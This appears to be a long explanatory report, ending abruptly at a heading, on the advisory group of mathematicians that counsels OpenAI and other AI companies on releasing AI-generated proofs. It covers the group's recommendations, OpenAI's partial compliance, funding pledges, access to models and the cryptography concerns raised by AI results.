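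To make up for this, the group put a feedback form on its website on the day of the announcement. By September 29 it had received more than 600 replies, or about 75 a day. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), the group's first set of recommendations, reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its proposals. A plurality is the most common answer, which can be less than half. Respondents to an open form are also not a random sample, though 600 of them probably raised objections that nine colleagues would have missed.

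### Pay, publication and confidentiality

The terms come from two places, the group's own page and OpenAI's September announcement, which Darth Sahara summarises.

| Subject | Arrangement | Stated by |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Members receive none | Both |
| Publication | The group can publish its own recommendations, and plans to do so on its website | Both |
| Clients | Any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly | The group |
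| Decisions | Each company makes its own and is responsible for them | The group |
| Public comment | Members may comment on OpenAI's effect on mathematics and give advice it has not asked for | OpenAI |
| Membership | Can change without OpenAI's consent | OpenAI |
| Outside the remit | How OpenAI develops its internal mathematical models | OpenAI |

OpenAI made its commitments in a blog post and could revise them in another. But it has little leverage over the members, because it does not pay or appoint them. It could stop sharing information with the group, but members could then say so publicly.

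The group's page does not give a term of office, a procedure for choosing new members, or a rule for settling disagreements. Such a rule could soon matter, because two members, Gowers and Hairer, differ widely on the medallists' statement. Readers also cannot tell whether all nine members support every recommendation or some accepted a compromise.

The Institute for Advanced Study provides technical support, which Hairer described as mainly help with computing, legal questions and communications. The legal help is particularly useful to volunteers who have to agree on confidentiality with a large company. Neither Hairer nor the group's page mentions money from an AI company. The group wants companies to spend money on helping people understand AI proofs, but it recommended that existing nonprofit organisations, not the group itself or the companies, decide which projects receive it.

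Hairer wrote that members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whose advice they seek, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". He did not list these requirements, but they presumably cover results a company has not yet published.

Even an ordinary confidentiality rule can make it hard to consult others. A member who wants to know whether a new proof repeats an old idea may need to ask a specialist, who can hardly answer without seeing the proof. The group's survey was similarly limited, because it asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release a large number of results when the company had given no details of them. Respondents could suggest general standards for citation and exposition, but they could not say which results needed special care.

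### Does the group check proofs?

The group advises companies on how to present and release proofs. As far as its public statements show, it does not referee them. Its stated task in September was to help OpenAI coordinate the release of results that the company reported its model had produced. With this wording, the group attributed the results to OpenAI and did not vouch for them itself.

OpenAI described the group's role a little more broadly, as helping to "guide the review and communication" of AI results. Someone can guide a review without reading the proof, by recommending who should check it and what they should look for. But readers can easily misread the phrase to mean that the group carries out the review. InternetUA went further, reporting in its headline that OpenAI had brought in the mathematicians to evaluate AI results.

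That headline is partly true, because OpenAI also plans to ask the group how significant new results are. A mathematician can often judge this from a theorem's statement alone. A number theorist could see at once that the October theorem on the zeta function was important, but might need months to check its proof. The group could therefore tell OpenAI which results deserved the most attention without checking any of the proofs.

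The group's nine members could not have refereed the October release in the time they had. It contained 722 manuscripts and came out 15 days after the group was announced, so each member would have had to referee about 80 manuscripts, or more than five a day. Individual members may have read papers in their own fields. De Lellis and Hairer, for example, have both worked on the equations of fluid motion. But neither OpenAI nor the group has presented the release as checked by the group.

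The group also recommends that others check the results. When a person fully understands a result, the group wants that person to submit a paper to a journal in the usual way. For the rest, it asks the company to search the literature, provide a formal proof where possible, and pay for the work that mathematicians need to do afterwards.

### How much influence does OpenAI have?

OpenAI set the group's first task. It had already trained the model, obtained the results and decided to publish them, and the group advised on what should happen next. OpenAI also ruled out some subjects in advance, including the pace of its own mathematical work. Wood also chose to keep to a narrow subject, telling The Harvard Crimson that she was "not expert enough" to discuss safeguards for AI in general.

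The group went beyond OpenAI's question, however. It addressed its September recommendations to every AI company with a significant effect on mathematics, and began by asking them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. "We do not endorse this practice," it wrote. Members who depended on OpenAI for money or their seats would have found it much harder to write this, since the company was about to publish hundreds of results it had obtained that way.

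A bigger problem is that the group has less information than OpenAI. OpenAI has the model, the prompts, the records of failed attempts and the full reasoning behind each proof, and the published terms give the group no right to see them. A financial auditor can refuse to approve a company's accounts until the company hands over its records, but OpenAI does not need the group's approval to publish. The group asked companies to disclose their prompts and say how many comparable problems a model had failed to solve. If OpenAI gives an incomplete answer, the group may have no way to find out.

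OpenAI can also ignore the advice, as Hairer pointed out the day after the announcement. The group's main power is to make this embarrassing by publishing its recommendations, so that anyone can compare them with what a company does. This comparison is easiest for specific requests, such as including a cost estimate with each result. It is harder for a request to search the literature thoroughly, because a company can say it has done so and only a specialist in the right field will notice what it missed.

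Hairer's worry about publicity was reasonable. OpenAI used the group's name as the title of its September announcement, so readers could easily connect the group with the results, although the post did not claim that the group had approved them. The press then strengthened the connection on its own. Europa Press' *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced the group's formation, under a headline about the company leaning on elite mathematicians after the Navier–Stokes controversy.

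The group's promise to treat all companies alike has had little testing. OpenAI is the only client it has named, and no other company appears to have become one since. Anthropic has published major proofs since then, so the group's services would be relevant to it. The group has announced no change in its members or terms. If a second company asked for advice, confidentiality would become more delicate, because the nine members might learn that two rivals were close to solving the same problem. September's dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations began with a rumour of that kind.

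### Should mathematicians take part?

Hairer argued that critics of poor scholarship could hardly refuse to give advice on it. He also joined because AI has already changed research and raised difficult questions about who deserves credit for an idea and who had it first. Mathematicians will settle many of these questions among themselves, but Hairer saw no sense in an "ostrich" approach of refusing on principle to talk to the companies involved. Some of the questions need a company's cooperation. For example, mathematicians can agree that the prompts for an AI-written paper should be public, but only the company can release them.

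He conceded that the group might do "a terrible job" of representing mathematicians, and he expected any advice it gave to upset a sizable fraction of them. When he wrote, its nine members had not yet decided what to recommend.

Jérôme Buzzi had objected that AI companies could have hired academics if they cared about scholarship, and that mathematicians should organise among themselves instead. OpenAI did employ mathematicians, and its August papers still lacked important citations. This supports Buzzi's suspicion that scholarship was not a priority, but also suggests that hiring more mathematicians would not have been enough. In its first recommendations, the group publicly told OpenAI to stop what it was doing, which employees may find hard to do.

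Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, made a similar case after the October release. He complained that OpenAI's papers were "atrociously written" despite containing some tremendous ideas, and that they broke mathematicians' rules on attribution. But he pointed out that mathematicians have much more control over hiring, publishing and training students than over trillion-dollar companies, and thought they should focus on those areas.

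This is a good argument against making the group the profession's main response to AI, but a weaker one against having the group at all. Its nine volunteers take up very little of the profession's time, and other mathematicians have been working on the matters Calegari lists. At the October meeting at Harvard, only one of the five working groups dealt with collaboration between universities and AI companies. Harvard CMSA recommended changes to hiring and evaluation that departments could begin immediately, and lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government, guided by mathematicians. A separate meeting in September covered doctoral training.

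The day after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026). It wrote that OpenAI had claimed to derive its legitimacy from the Advisory Group while ignoring the central premise of the group's advice, the request not to test advanced problems on internal models.

AHM is right that the group put this request first and that it was not a minor technical point. But the group wrote its other recommendations for companies that would go ahead despite the request, and it wanted them to release significant results as soon as they responsibly could. Publishing the proofs was therefore compatible with the group's advice, although OpenAI had obtained them in a way that went against that advice.

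A boycott would deny OpenAI the use of the group's reputation. It would also leave the company to set its own standards for publishing results it already had, and mathematicians would still have to deal with the papers. Members can leave if they decide OpenAI is benefiting from their names without listening to them, and the published terms don't stop them from explaining why.

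## What did the Advisory Group recommend, and has its advice been followed?

On September 29, 2026, eight days after announcing its existence, the Advisory Group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. OpenAI released its manuscripts a week later and followed part of the advice. It reported how many problems the model had tried, supplied many formal proofs, and soon pledged money to help people understand the results. But it kept the manuscripts in its own repository and published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the 372 results.

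The group first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The rest of its advice is for companies that continue anyway.

### The survey

To prepare its advice, the group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would mean, given that OpenAI had announced many results but no details. According to AGMAI, a "clear plurality" of the more than 600 people who replied supported the recommendations.

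AGMAI gave no percentages with this claim, and its website had promised respondents that it would not publish their replies without permission. If 600 people choose among four policies, 240 of them (40%) can form a clear plurality while the other 360 want something else. Some might want stricter conditions and others immediate publication of everything by the company. The group had also announced itself on Terence Tao's blog, whose readers probably follow AI more closely than most mathematicians do.

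The group asked mathematicians about one company that already had its results, but used their answers to make recommendations to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. A mathematician who wanted OpenAI to publish quickly because the proofs already existed might give different advice to a company that had not yet started. The survey is therefore better evidence of what mathematicians wanted from OpenAI in September than of support for a permanent code. Most of the recommendations would be reasonable even without the survey, because they ask companies to do what mathematicians already expect of each other, such as citing earlier work and writing clearly.

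### The principles

AGMAI pointed out that a person can now prompt a model to write a proof without being able to understand it, check it or take responsibility for it, as mathematicians expect of an author. It proposed three principles:

- A company that produces significant results should release them responsibly, as soon as possible.
- If nobody understands the results yet, the company must take responsibility for ensuring that people come to understand them, and should provide significant support, including funding.
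- Mathematicians should lead the work of understanding the results, and the company should not direct it.

Prompt release helps people who are working on a problem that a company has already solved. A doctoral student could otherwise spend a year looking for an answer the company already has. But waiting a few more weeks would allow better citations and more formal proofs. The group would let a company publish before it has a formal proof if waiting would cause "unacceptable delays", as long as the company makes the proof's status clear. The group made no similar exception for searching the literature or rewriting the papers.

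The group wanted companies to fund the work of understanding the proofs without controlling it. A company that controlled the money could spend it all on workshops about the proofs that best advertised its model, leaving valuable ideas in less famous results unread.

### Who understands the proof?

The recommendations depend on whether a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it. If so, the usual rules for preprints, journals and talks apply, even if an AI system did much of the work. The November paper on the Euler equations by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu roughly meets this condition, because the three mathematicians rewrote the AI's first version and put their names on it.

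The special rules apply to output that the people who prompted the AI system do not understand. The company would have to follow them for a proof that its own staff could not understand, even if an outside specialist could understand it within a day.

Some cases fall in between. A mathematician at the company might understand the strategy of a 200-page proof but rely on Lean for the long calculations. The company would have to decide whether that counts as full understanding, and it has a financial reason to say yes, because the group asks it to pay for further work on proofs that nobody understands. But if it said yes, it would need a named person to give talks and answer a referee's questions. Someone who had only skimmed the proof would soon struggle, so companies would find it hard to falsely claim full understanding of important results.

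### What should a company publish with a proof?

The group asked companies to search the literature for ideas related to those in a proof, and to cite the papers that introduced them even if the model discovered the ideas independently.

A search for earlier work should cover the main ideas in a proof as well as the problem it solves. OpenAI's sphere-packing theorem from August was new, so a search for the theorem would not have turned up the 2016 paper whose argument the proof reused. Someone would have had to break the proof into its main ideas and search for each one separately, a task well suited to a language model trained on a wide range of text.

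AGMAI also recommended that the company have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise theorem statements. It complained of "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology" that make papers almost incomprehensible. It accepted that current models may not write or attribute ideas as well as mathematicians expect, but said companies must still do the best they can.

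Making the manuscripts clearer before publishing them would save time overall, because the company would only have to fix each paper once and readers wouldn't each have to struggle with it. If a clearer version of each of the 722 manuscripts saved five readers ten hours each, the total saving would be about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work.

One reader's difficulty with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, published three weeks before the recommendations, suggests why introductions matter. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), a Chinese article on efforts to check AI proofs, reports that Justin Solomon, a computer scientist and associate dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave up on the paper within its opening pages. Specialists in fluid equations may still have been able to follow the proof, but an introduction should help readers from neighbouring fields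 decide whether a paper is useful to them.

AGMAI also urged companies not to treat releases as marketing for their models. It wrote that this practice has "substantial negative externalities", meaning burdens on people other than those who benefit. Mathematicians have to correct, explain and attribute the results, while the company gets the publicity. The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) welcomed the document and singled out this passage. He also liked that the group had first invited companies not to do such work at all.

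### Where should the papers go?

The group wanted companies to deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. It wanted each paper to have a persistent identifier, a code that still leads to the paper if its web address changes. It also wanted the repository to record any later changes to the papers, and thought that letting readers comment on them would be particularly useful.

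Papers in such a repository would remain available even if the company lost interest in the project, changed its website or went out of business.

### What should it disclose?

For each result, the group asked for the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also strongly encouraged companies to include material such as the model's original, unedited output.

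The prompts can show how much of an idea came from a person. The cost helps other researchers judge whether they could afford to repeat the work, as long as it is clear what the figure covers. OpenAI put the computing cost of all ten of its August results at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean up to $2,000 for each result, which would make the total as much as ten times higher. A separate figure for each result would have prevented the confusion.

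The group asked companies to formalise their proofs as far as possible. If a formal proof is incomplete, the company should say what is missing, such as standard theorems that mathematicians already accept.

The group also wanted the company to explain how it came to use AI on each problem. If the company released many results together, the group wanted a further document with a full list of them, an explanation of how the company chose the problems, and the number of others "of comparable difficulty" that the model had tried and failed to solve.

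Models with the same overall success rate can still differ a lot. The table shows two imaginary models with the same overall rate as OpenAI's, assuming that 400 of the 4,000 problems were famous.

| | Famous problems solved | Other problems solved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12 of 400 (3%) | 360 of 3,600 (10%) | 372 of 4,000 |
| Model 2 | 100 of 400 (25%) | 272 of 3,600 (7.6%) | 372 of 4,000 |

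Someone working on a famous problem would have much more reason to try the second model, or to worry that it will solve the problem first. Readers can't tell the two models apart from the overall rate of 9.3%, but they could from separate figures for each level of difficulty.

### Who should pay for understanding?

The first step in the group's plan is to publish a proof with all this information, and the second is to support the people who will work out what the proof means. The group wanted the amount of support to depend on how important and complex the results are. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026), a Spanish summary of the document, lists grants and conferences among the activities that companies could fund.

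The group wanted the recipients to be chosen by nonprofit institutions that already have procedures for awarding grants. Otherwise, a company could create a new foundation and fill its board with friendly mathematicians. The group's nine members also ruled themselves out of choosing recipients, because many applicants would be their colleagues or former students.

### How does the October release compare?

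TechSpot reported that OpenAI said it had followed the group's publication recommendations, though not all of them. In its October post, OpenAI wrote only that it had "drawn on" the group's advice and its public recommendations, which suggests that the group also advised the company privately. Outsiders can compare the release only with the published recommendations.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
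|---|---|---|
| Search for earlier ideas and cite them | Cited some earlier work, but Xie found repeated arguments without citations | Partly |
| Write in a conventional, readable style | Calegari and Dana Moshkovitz both found the writing very poor | No |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub | No |
| Record later changes | Published a history of withdrawals and revisions | Yes |
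| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" | No |
| Publish the prompts and a reasoning summary for each result | Did so for ten of 372 results | Partly |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Estimated computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro use, about three for an average result | Partly |
| Formalise as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the results | Partly |
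| List all the results in one document | Published an overview of all 372 families | Yes |
| Report failures and explain the choice of problems | Reported about 4,000 problems tried, but no selection rule or figures by difficulty | Partly |
| Fund understanding through existing nonprofits | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, without naming an organiser | Not yet |

The verdicts on citation and style are less certain than the others because they depend on how specialists reacted to a few manuscripts. But OpenAI promised to improve both "for future releases", which implies it knew the October papers fell short.

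The week between the recommendations and the release was probably too short to formalise hundreds of long proofs, but long enough to publish the prompts, since most results took only one prompt each. OpenAI did not explain in its post why it published only ten. Some prompts may reveal methods that it wants to keep from competitors, or show that its staff gave the model useful hints.

### Did the advice improve on August?

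OpenAI had met several of these recommendations more fully in August, before the group existed. As noze notes, the August files include challenges for re-checking the proofs, which the group later asked every company to supply.

| | August release | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of the model's reasoning | 10 of 10 results | 10 of 372 results |
| Complete formal proofs | 10 of 10 results | About 156 of 372 results |
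| Computing | About $2,000 in total | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro use per result |
| Number of problems tried | Not published | About 4,000 |

The October release was much bigger than August's, so this comparison is a little unfair. OpenAI supplied about 15 times as many formal proofs, though they covered a smaller share of the results. But it published no more accounts of the model's reasoning, and an hour of ChatGPT Pro use is harder to interpret than a price in dollars.

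The clearest improvement was in reporting how many problems were tried. The group probably deserves some credit, since it had asked for this figure a week earlier, but Willison had already pointed out in August that it was missing.

### OpenAI's repository on GitHub

OpenAI acknowledged that its repository did not fully meet the group's request and wrote that it was still exploring "community-hosted alternatives for this release which meet the committee's guidelines". The words "for this release" suggest it was considering moving the manuscripts already on GitHub, not only finding a better place for later ones. On October 16, ten days after publication, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) still gave a count of the manuscripts in OpenAI's own repository. The company does not appear to have moved them since.

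GitHub is convenient for Lean files because programmers can download them, run the checks and suggest corrections. But OpenAI controls the repository, and Microsoft, which develops its own AI models, owns GitHub.

OpenAI could have kept using GitHub and also deposited copies in an archive such as Zenodo. Zenodo, run by the European physics laboratory CERN, gives each deposit a permanent identifier and keeps earlier versions. It would not have provided everything the group wanted, such as a place for mathematicians to discuss each proof, but it would have made the manuscripts much less dependent on OpenAI.

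Mathematicians may have to build some of the missing infrastructure themselves. After the October meeting at Harvard, CMSA recommended that the mathematical community build "connected, curated" repositories and find ways to publish databases and interactive work as well as papers. It also called for shared resources and new ways to organise knowledge and track progress in large collaborations. Such a system would suit a release of several hundred related manuscripts better than a simple archive.

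The three withdrawals on October 7 were an early test of the repository's revision system. According to 凤凰网, the conventions of one manuscript required a value of −1, but the model used +1. With the correct sign, a count that should have been zero was not, so a theorem that the proof relied on no longer applied. The other two manuscripts depended on this one, and one of them was about the Hodge conjecture for products of K3 surfaces, which are a special kind of four-dimensional shape.

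OpenAI recorded the mistake in its public history, as the group had wanted. Retraction Watch links to one of the withdrawn manuscripts, which is about shapes called abelian eightfolds and is dated September 18. If the manuscript was finished that day, OpenAI had 18 days to look for the error before publishing.

### The $15 million for mathematicians

In its October post, OpenAI promised to fund workshops and other programmes on major AI results. It did not say how much it would spend, who would choose the organisers, or who would decide which results were major. If OpenAI chose the organisers and the results itself, it would be directing the work of understanding those results, which the group had asked companies not to do.

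Nine days later, the Simons Foundation (2026), a New York charity that funds mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort, in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, to help mathematicians with the rapid rise of AI in their field. The foundation fits the group's description. It has supported mathematics for decades, including the development of Lean, and it will choose which proposals to fund. EconoTimes reports that the money can pay for workshops, conferences and other activities that help researchers assess AI results and develop standards for reviewing them.

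Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as a response to mathematicians' anger. That may well have been a motive, but OpenAI closely followed the group's advice on who should award the grants.

The $15 million includes some non-cash support. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI is giving $5 million, plus access to its models and computing power. Anthropic's $5 million includes money, computing and the use of Claude. If the published total is the sum of the three partners' contributions, the foundation accounts for the remaining $5 million. EconoTimes noted in October that the announcements gave an individual amount only for OpenAI.

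Free access can help researchers who would otherwise have to pay for it, and Moshkovitz needed an AI model to read the Unique Games proof. But giving away its own product costs a company less than giving the same amount in cash, and researchers may come to depend on the product. Free access could also influence which questions they study, even though the companies do not choose the grants.

OpenAI's $5 million is comparable to the several million dollars it spent on computing for Navier–Stokes alone. The whole $15 million comes to about $40,000 for each of the 372 October results, which would pay for about five months of a junior researcher's time per result, assuming $100,000 a year. But the money also has to cover results from other companies, AI-assisted work by mathematicians, and discussions about standards. It could be enough to understand many of the most important proofs, but it leaves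 little for the rest of the release.

It is also unclear from the pledge what happened to OpenAI's promised workshops, which may be part of the Simons effort or a separate programme. On October 16, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI planned to give more information later but had not set a date. OpenAI has committed money and left the decisions to an existing nonprofit, but it is too early to judge how much understanding this will produce.

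### Later releases

OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26 with a Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The group wanted to encourage this kind of community-led work, and it happened too quickly to depend on a new grant. However, the result was exceptionally important, so many computer scientists had reason to study it immediately. Few of the October manuscripts are likely to attract as many readers.

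Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. This provided some of the information the group had asked for about how AI came to solve a particular problem. Readers would still need the prompts to judge what "no human input" meant. When OpenAI made a similar claim about Navier–Stokes in September, it left out a good deal of steering by its staff.

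Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof of a Navier–Stokes blowup without a force was closer to the usual academic route, because two named mathematicians were responsible for it. But they announced it with an unpolished paper and without the data behind their computed solution. Having named authors therefore does not guarantee a complete first version, though it does tell readers whom to ask for the data.

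Anthropic's release of four papers on lattice cryptography, on November 30, was more careful in that a panel of cryptographers had presumably seen the results in advance. The papers are about methods for protecting information against future quantum computers, and a mistaken impression of what they proved could have caused alarm. Lean had checked the proofs. The panel, called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an initial assessment before the month ended, explaining that the main attack does not break the current US standards for such cryptography. AGMAI had not asked companies to arrange an expert reading before publication, but one would help with important results in any field.

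On December 4, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. According to the technology site GeekRadar, the papers include a Lean proof of the main result. Specialists can organise a seminar around six papers on one question much more easily than around 722 papers on hundreds of questions.

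Companies have moved towards the group's advice most clearly on formal proof. Every release from October 26 onwards for which the Lean work is known had a formal proof of at least the main argument, compared with fewer than half of the October 6 results. The group was probably not the main reason for this change, because OpenAI had already supplied Lean proofs in August and AI systems were becoming much faster at writing them.

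The group objected most to companies obtaining these results with models that other mathematicians could not use, and OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to do so. A complete set of papers and Lean files makes the results easier to check, but it does not let anyone else try the same model on the problem.

The group does not appear to have published any further recommendations. Its September document has no deadline for OpenAI to move the October manuscripts to an independent repository, and the group has not published its own assessment of how well OpenAI or Anthropic followed the advice.

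## Who decides how fast this work goes and who may use the model?

OpenAI decides how fast the work goes and who may use the model. Сизов reported that, in its September announcement, OpenAI said the Advisory Group would not be responsible for advising the company on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics. The group's own terms give it no decision-making power at any company.

OpenAI agreed that AGMAI's members could offer advice it had not asked for. They did so eight days later, opening their recommendations by asking companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". OpenAI did not mention the request in its October post, but argued that it was important to continue.

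### What would stopping mean?

The group's request is narrower than a general slowdown. Companies could train new models as fast as they liked, as long as they kept them away from advanced mathematics. The Harvard Crimson noted that a few days before the group announced itself, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to develop models more slowly.

It is not entirely clear which models the group meant. It first objects to models "that remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community", but its request then refers only to proprietary models. Read literally, the request would include the paid versions of ChatGPT that many mathematicians already use. The group presumably meant unreleased models. If so, a company could comply either by waiting until it releases a model to use it on open problems or by releasing the model sooner.

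An early release would probably speed up the work. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems with the August 28 model. If 10,000 mathematicians each tried a different one, that would be more than twice as many. This would add to the worries of anyone who, like the Fields medallists, fears that open problems are disappearing too quickly.

But those mathematicians would mostly choose problems they knew well. Someone who has worked on a question for years is more likely to recognise a borrowed idea in the proof and be able to explain it to others. More of the results would then have someone who understood them, and the group asks for no special rules in that case. So wider access might improve understanding more than a short delay would, even though it would not slow the work.

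A pause by OpenAI alone would not slow this work much, because Anthropic is doing it too. In October and November, its models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The group addressed its request to every company but cannot promise any of them that the others will stop.

### OpenAI's case for continuing

OpenAI wrote in October that it wants to give scientists "state-of-the-art capabilities", and that evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop those tools faster. The best models now score close to the maximum on questions with known answers, but developers can still use open problems to tell whether a change in training has improved a model.

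This is a good reason to test on some open problems, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed thousands. If a model can solve 10% of a large collection, a random sample of 400 problems would usually measure that rate to within about three percentage points. That is enough to detect a threefold improvement, such as the one OpenAI reported between Astra and the August 28 model, and it would leave the rest of the collection untested. Mathematicians could also lend companies problems they had solved but not yet published, so that a test would not take a question away from anyone.

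The other half of OpenAI's argument depends on scientists getting the tools, which the company had presented in July as its main aim. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free accounts for academics and argued that the benefits of the best AI should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced laboratories. OpenAI also said it would let researchers choose the problems and did not plan to "try to solve them all ourselves". Three days later it published its ten August results. By October its staff had chosen about 4,000 problems for a model that nobody else could use.

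### Equal access and a divided profession

AGMAI discussed access to powerful models in the third section of its recommendations. In Capucci's summary, the group thought companies would help mathematics more if they simply gave all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. This concern predates the group. According to the University of Edinburgh, one question behind the Leiden Declaration was what happens when a proof comes from a proprietary model that academic researchers cannot use.

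Readers who don't have access to the model find it harder to study its proofs. They cannot ask it to explain an unclear step, so Dana Moshkovitz had to use Astra, a weaker model, to understand the Unique Games manuscript. They also cannot give it the same problem with fewer hints to find out how much its success depended on the prompt.

Unequal access also affects careers. Tasmin, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, points out that people who work without AI put time and labour into a theorem, while people who prompt a model spend money on tokens. Both groups now compete for the same results, and only some mathematicians can use the strongest models. Tasmin expects "vast inequities" unless the profession changes what it rewards.

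Giving everyone the same model would remove only part of this inequality. Tasmin notes that a model's ability varies between fields and even between problems, so it may prove a hard theorem and write nonsense about an easy one. It could help one doctoral student much more than another with the same access, depending on the topics their supervisors had suggested.

Computing costs also affect who can make use of the model. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the rough estimates for the October release work out to between $1,000 and $11,000 per published result. A well-funded research group can afford to keep trying until something works, but a lecturer at a small college usually can't, even with access to the same model.

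Universities can reduce the damage without waiting for the companies. Harvard CMSA recommended that mathematicians preserve ways to contribute that don't depend on AI tools. Its participants wanted departments to value the expertise gained from an independent proof or partial progress, even if an AI system has produced overlapping work. They also wanted the profession to put less weight on being first when AI tools could have supplied the argument with little effort. They suggested that, for now, departments might accept job applications without future research plans, which would spare applicants from guessing which problems will still be open in a year.

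### The free accounts

OpenAI has offered two rounds of free access, on different terms.

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size of the programme | 100,000 researchers through 2027 | Up to 200,000 researchers |
| What each person gets | Roughly the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, for a year | ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan |
| Collaborators a recipient can invite | Up to four | Up to two |
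| How OpenAI chooses | Lottery for the first 10,000 places | First come, first served, for 50,000 new grants |

Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) gives the comparison with the Pro plan. The July programme also included Codex, higher usage limits, training and help from specialists. It covered all of science and engineering, but applicants had to work at degree-granting institutions with high research activity, which excluded many people at teaching colleges and anyone without an academic post.

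By August 10, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 people, for the first 10,000 places. If every applicant brought four collaborators, fewer than one team in six could get in. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announces 50,000 grants that could reach 150,000 people, but each person gets a more limited plan. The average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, so the difference between the plans could matter to someone attempting a hard problem.

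By default, OpenAI does not train its models on what participants share through the programme. After the dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts in Codex, mathematicians may care about this policy as much as the price.

The Institute for Advanced Study and the École normale supérieure already had access when the programme began. The institute later became the Advisory Group's host, and three of the group's nine members work at one of the two institutions. OpenAI gave the institutions access almost two months before the group existed, and this does not show that any of the three members used an account. Their institutions' access is still relevant because the group advises OpenAI on access.

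The free accounts provide models that OpenAI has released. At launch, the best of these was GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which was much weaker than the unreleased models OpenAI was using on open problems. The programme can narrow the gap between rich and poor departments, but it gives none of them the August 28 model.

### Why cryptography complicates a release

In its September announcement, OpenAI said that the possible applications of new mathematics were a reason to deploy the model's capabilities responsibly, and that it was still working out how to deploy them more broadly.

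Cryptography is the clearest example. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, the owner of a key multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product, along with an exponent. With the tiny primes 5 and 11, the product is 55, and the exponent could be 3. To send the number 7, someone calculates 7³ = 343 and divides by 55. The remainder, 13, is the encrypted message.

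The owner decrypts it by raising 13 to the power 27 and dividing by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7. The exponent 27 works because 3 × 27 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Anyone who can split 55 into 5 × 11 can find this secret exponent. Real keys use products of more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can split them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

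But nobody has proved that no such method exists. The security of RSA therefore depends on an open problem, which a model good at solving such problems might solve. Some newer systems rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Axios listed lattice cryptography among the subjects in which GPT-6 Astra had produced new results. The ability that lets a model prove that a lattice problem is hard could also help it find an attack on these systems.

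On December 5, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each company had discovered that certain cryptographic methods now in use online are weaker than people had thought. The problem lies in the underlying mathematics, but it does not affect the newer US standards, which rely on different mathematics to resist quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the models or the affected systems, so it is not known whether the August 28 model was involved. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the research did not break RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA.

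The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. If they had published the full argument and the prompts, as AGMAI recommends for ordinary results, attackers could have used them before people replaced the vulnerable systems. Replacement takes time even for the two companies, which now plan to move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

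A public release of the model could have a similar effect, because someone else might use it to find the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent them from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. It will be hard to do this without obstructing research. A number theorist and an attacker may both ask for a faster way to factor large numbers, and a filter strict enough to stop the attacker would also block the number theorist. It may therefore be easier to give mathematicians equal access in topology than in number theory.

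The joint statement also contains the best argument against stopping closed testing completely. If a company waits until after release to test a model's cryptographic ability, attackers can start looking for weaknesses at the same time as defenders. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

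This reasoning applies to tests of cryptography and to nearby parts of mathematics where a model might accidentally find an attack. It is much weaker for the rest of OpenAI's 4,000 problems. For example, a rival that found a winning strategy for Snaky first could not use it to break into bank accounts.

The companies wrote that they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not mention any outside limit on further testing.

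### Has OpenAI released the model?

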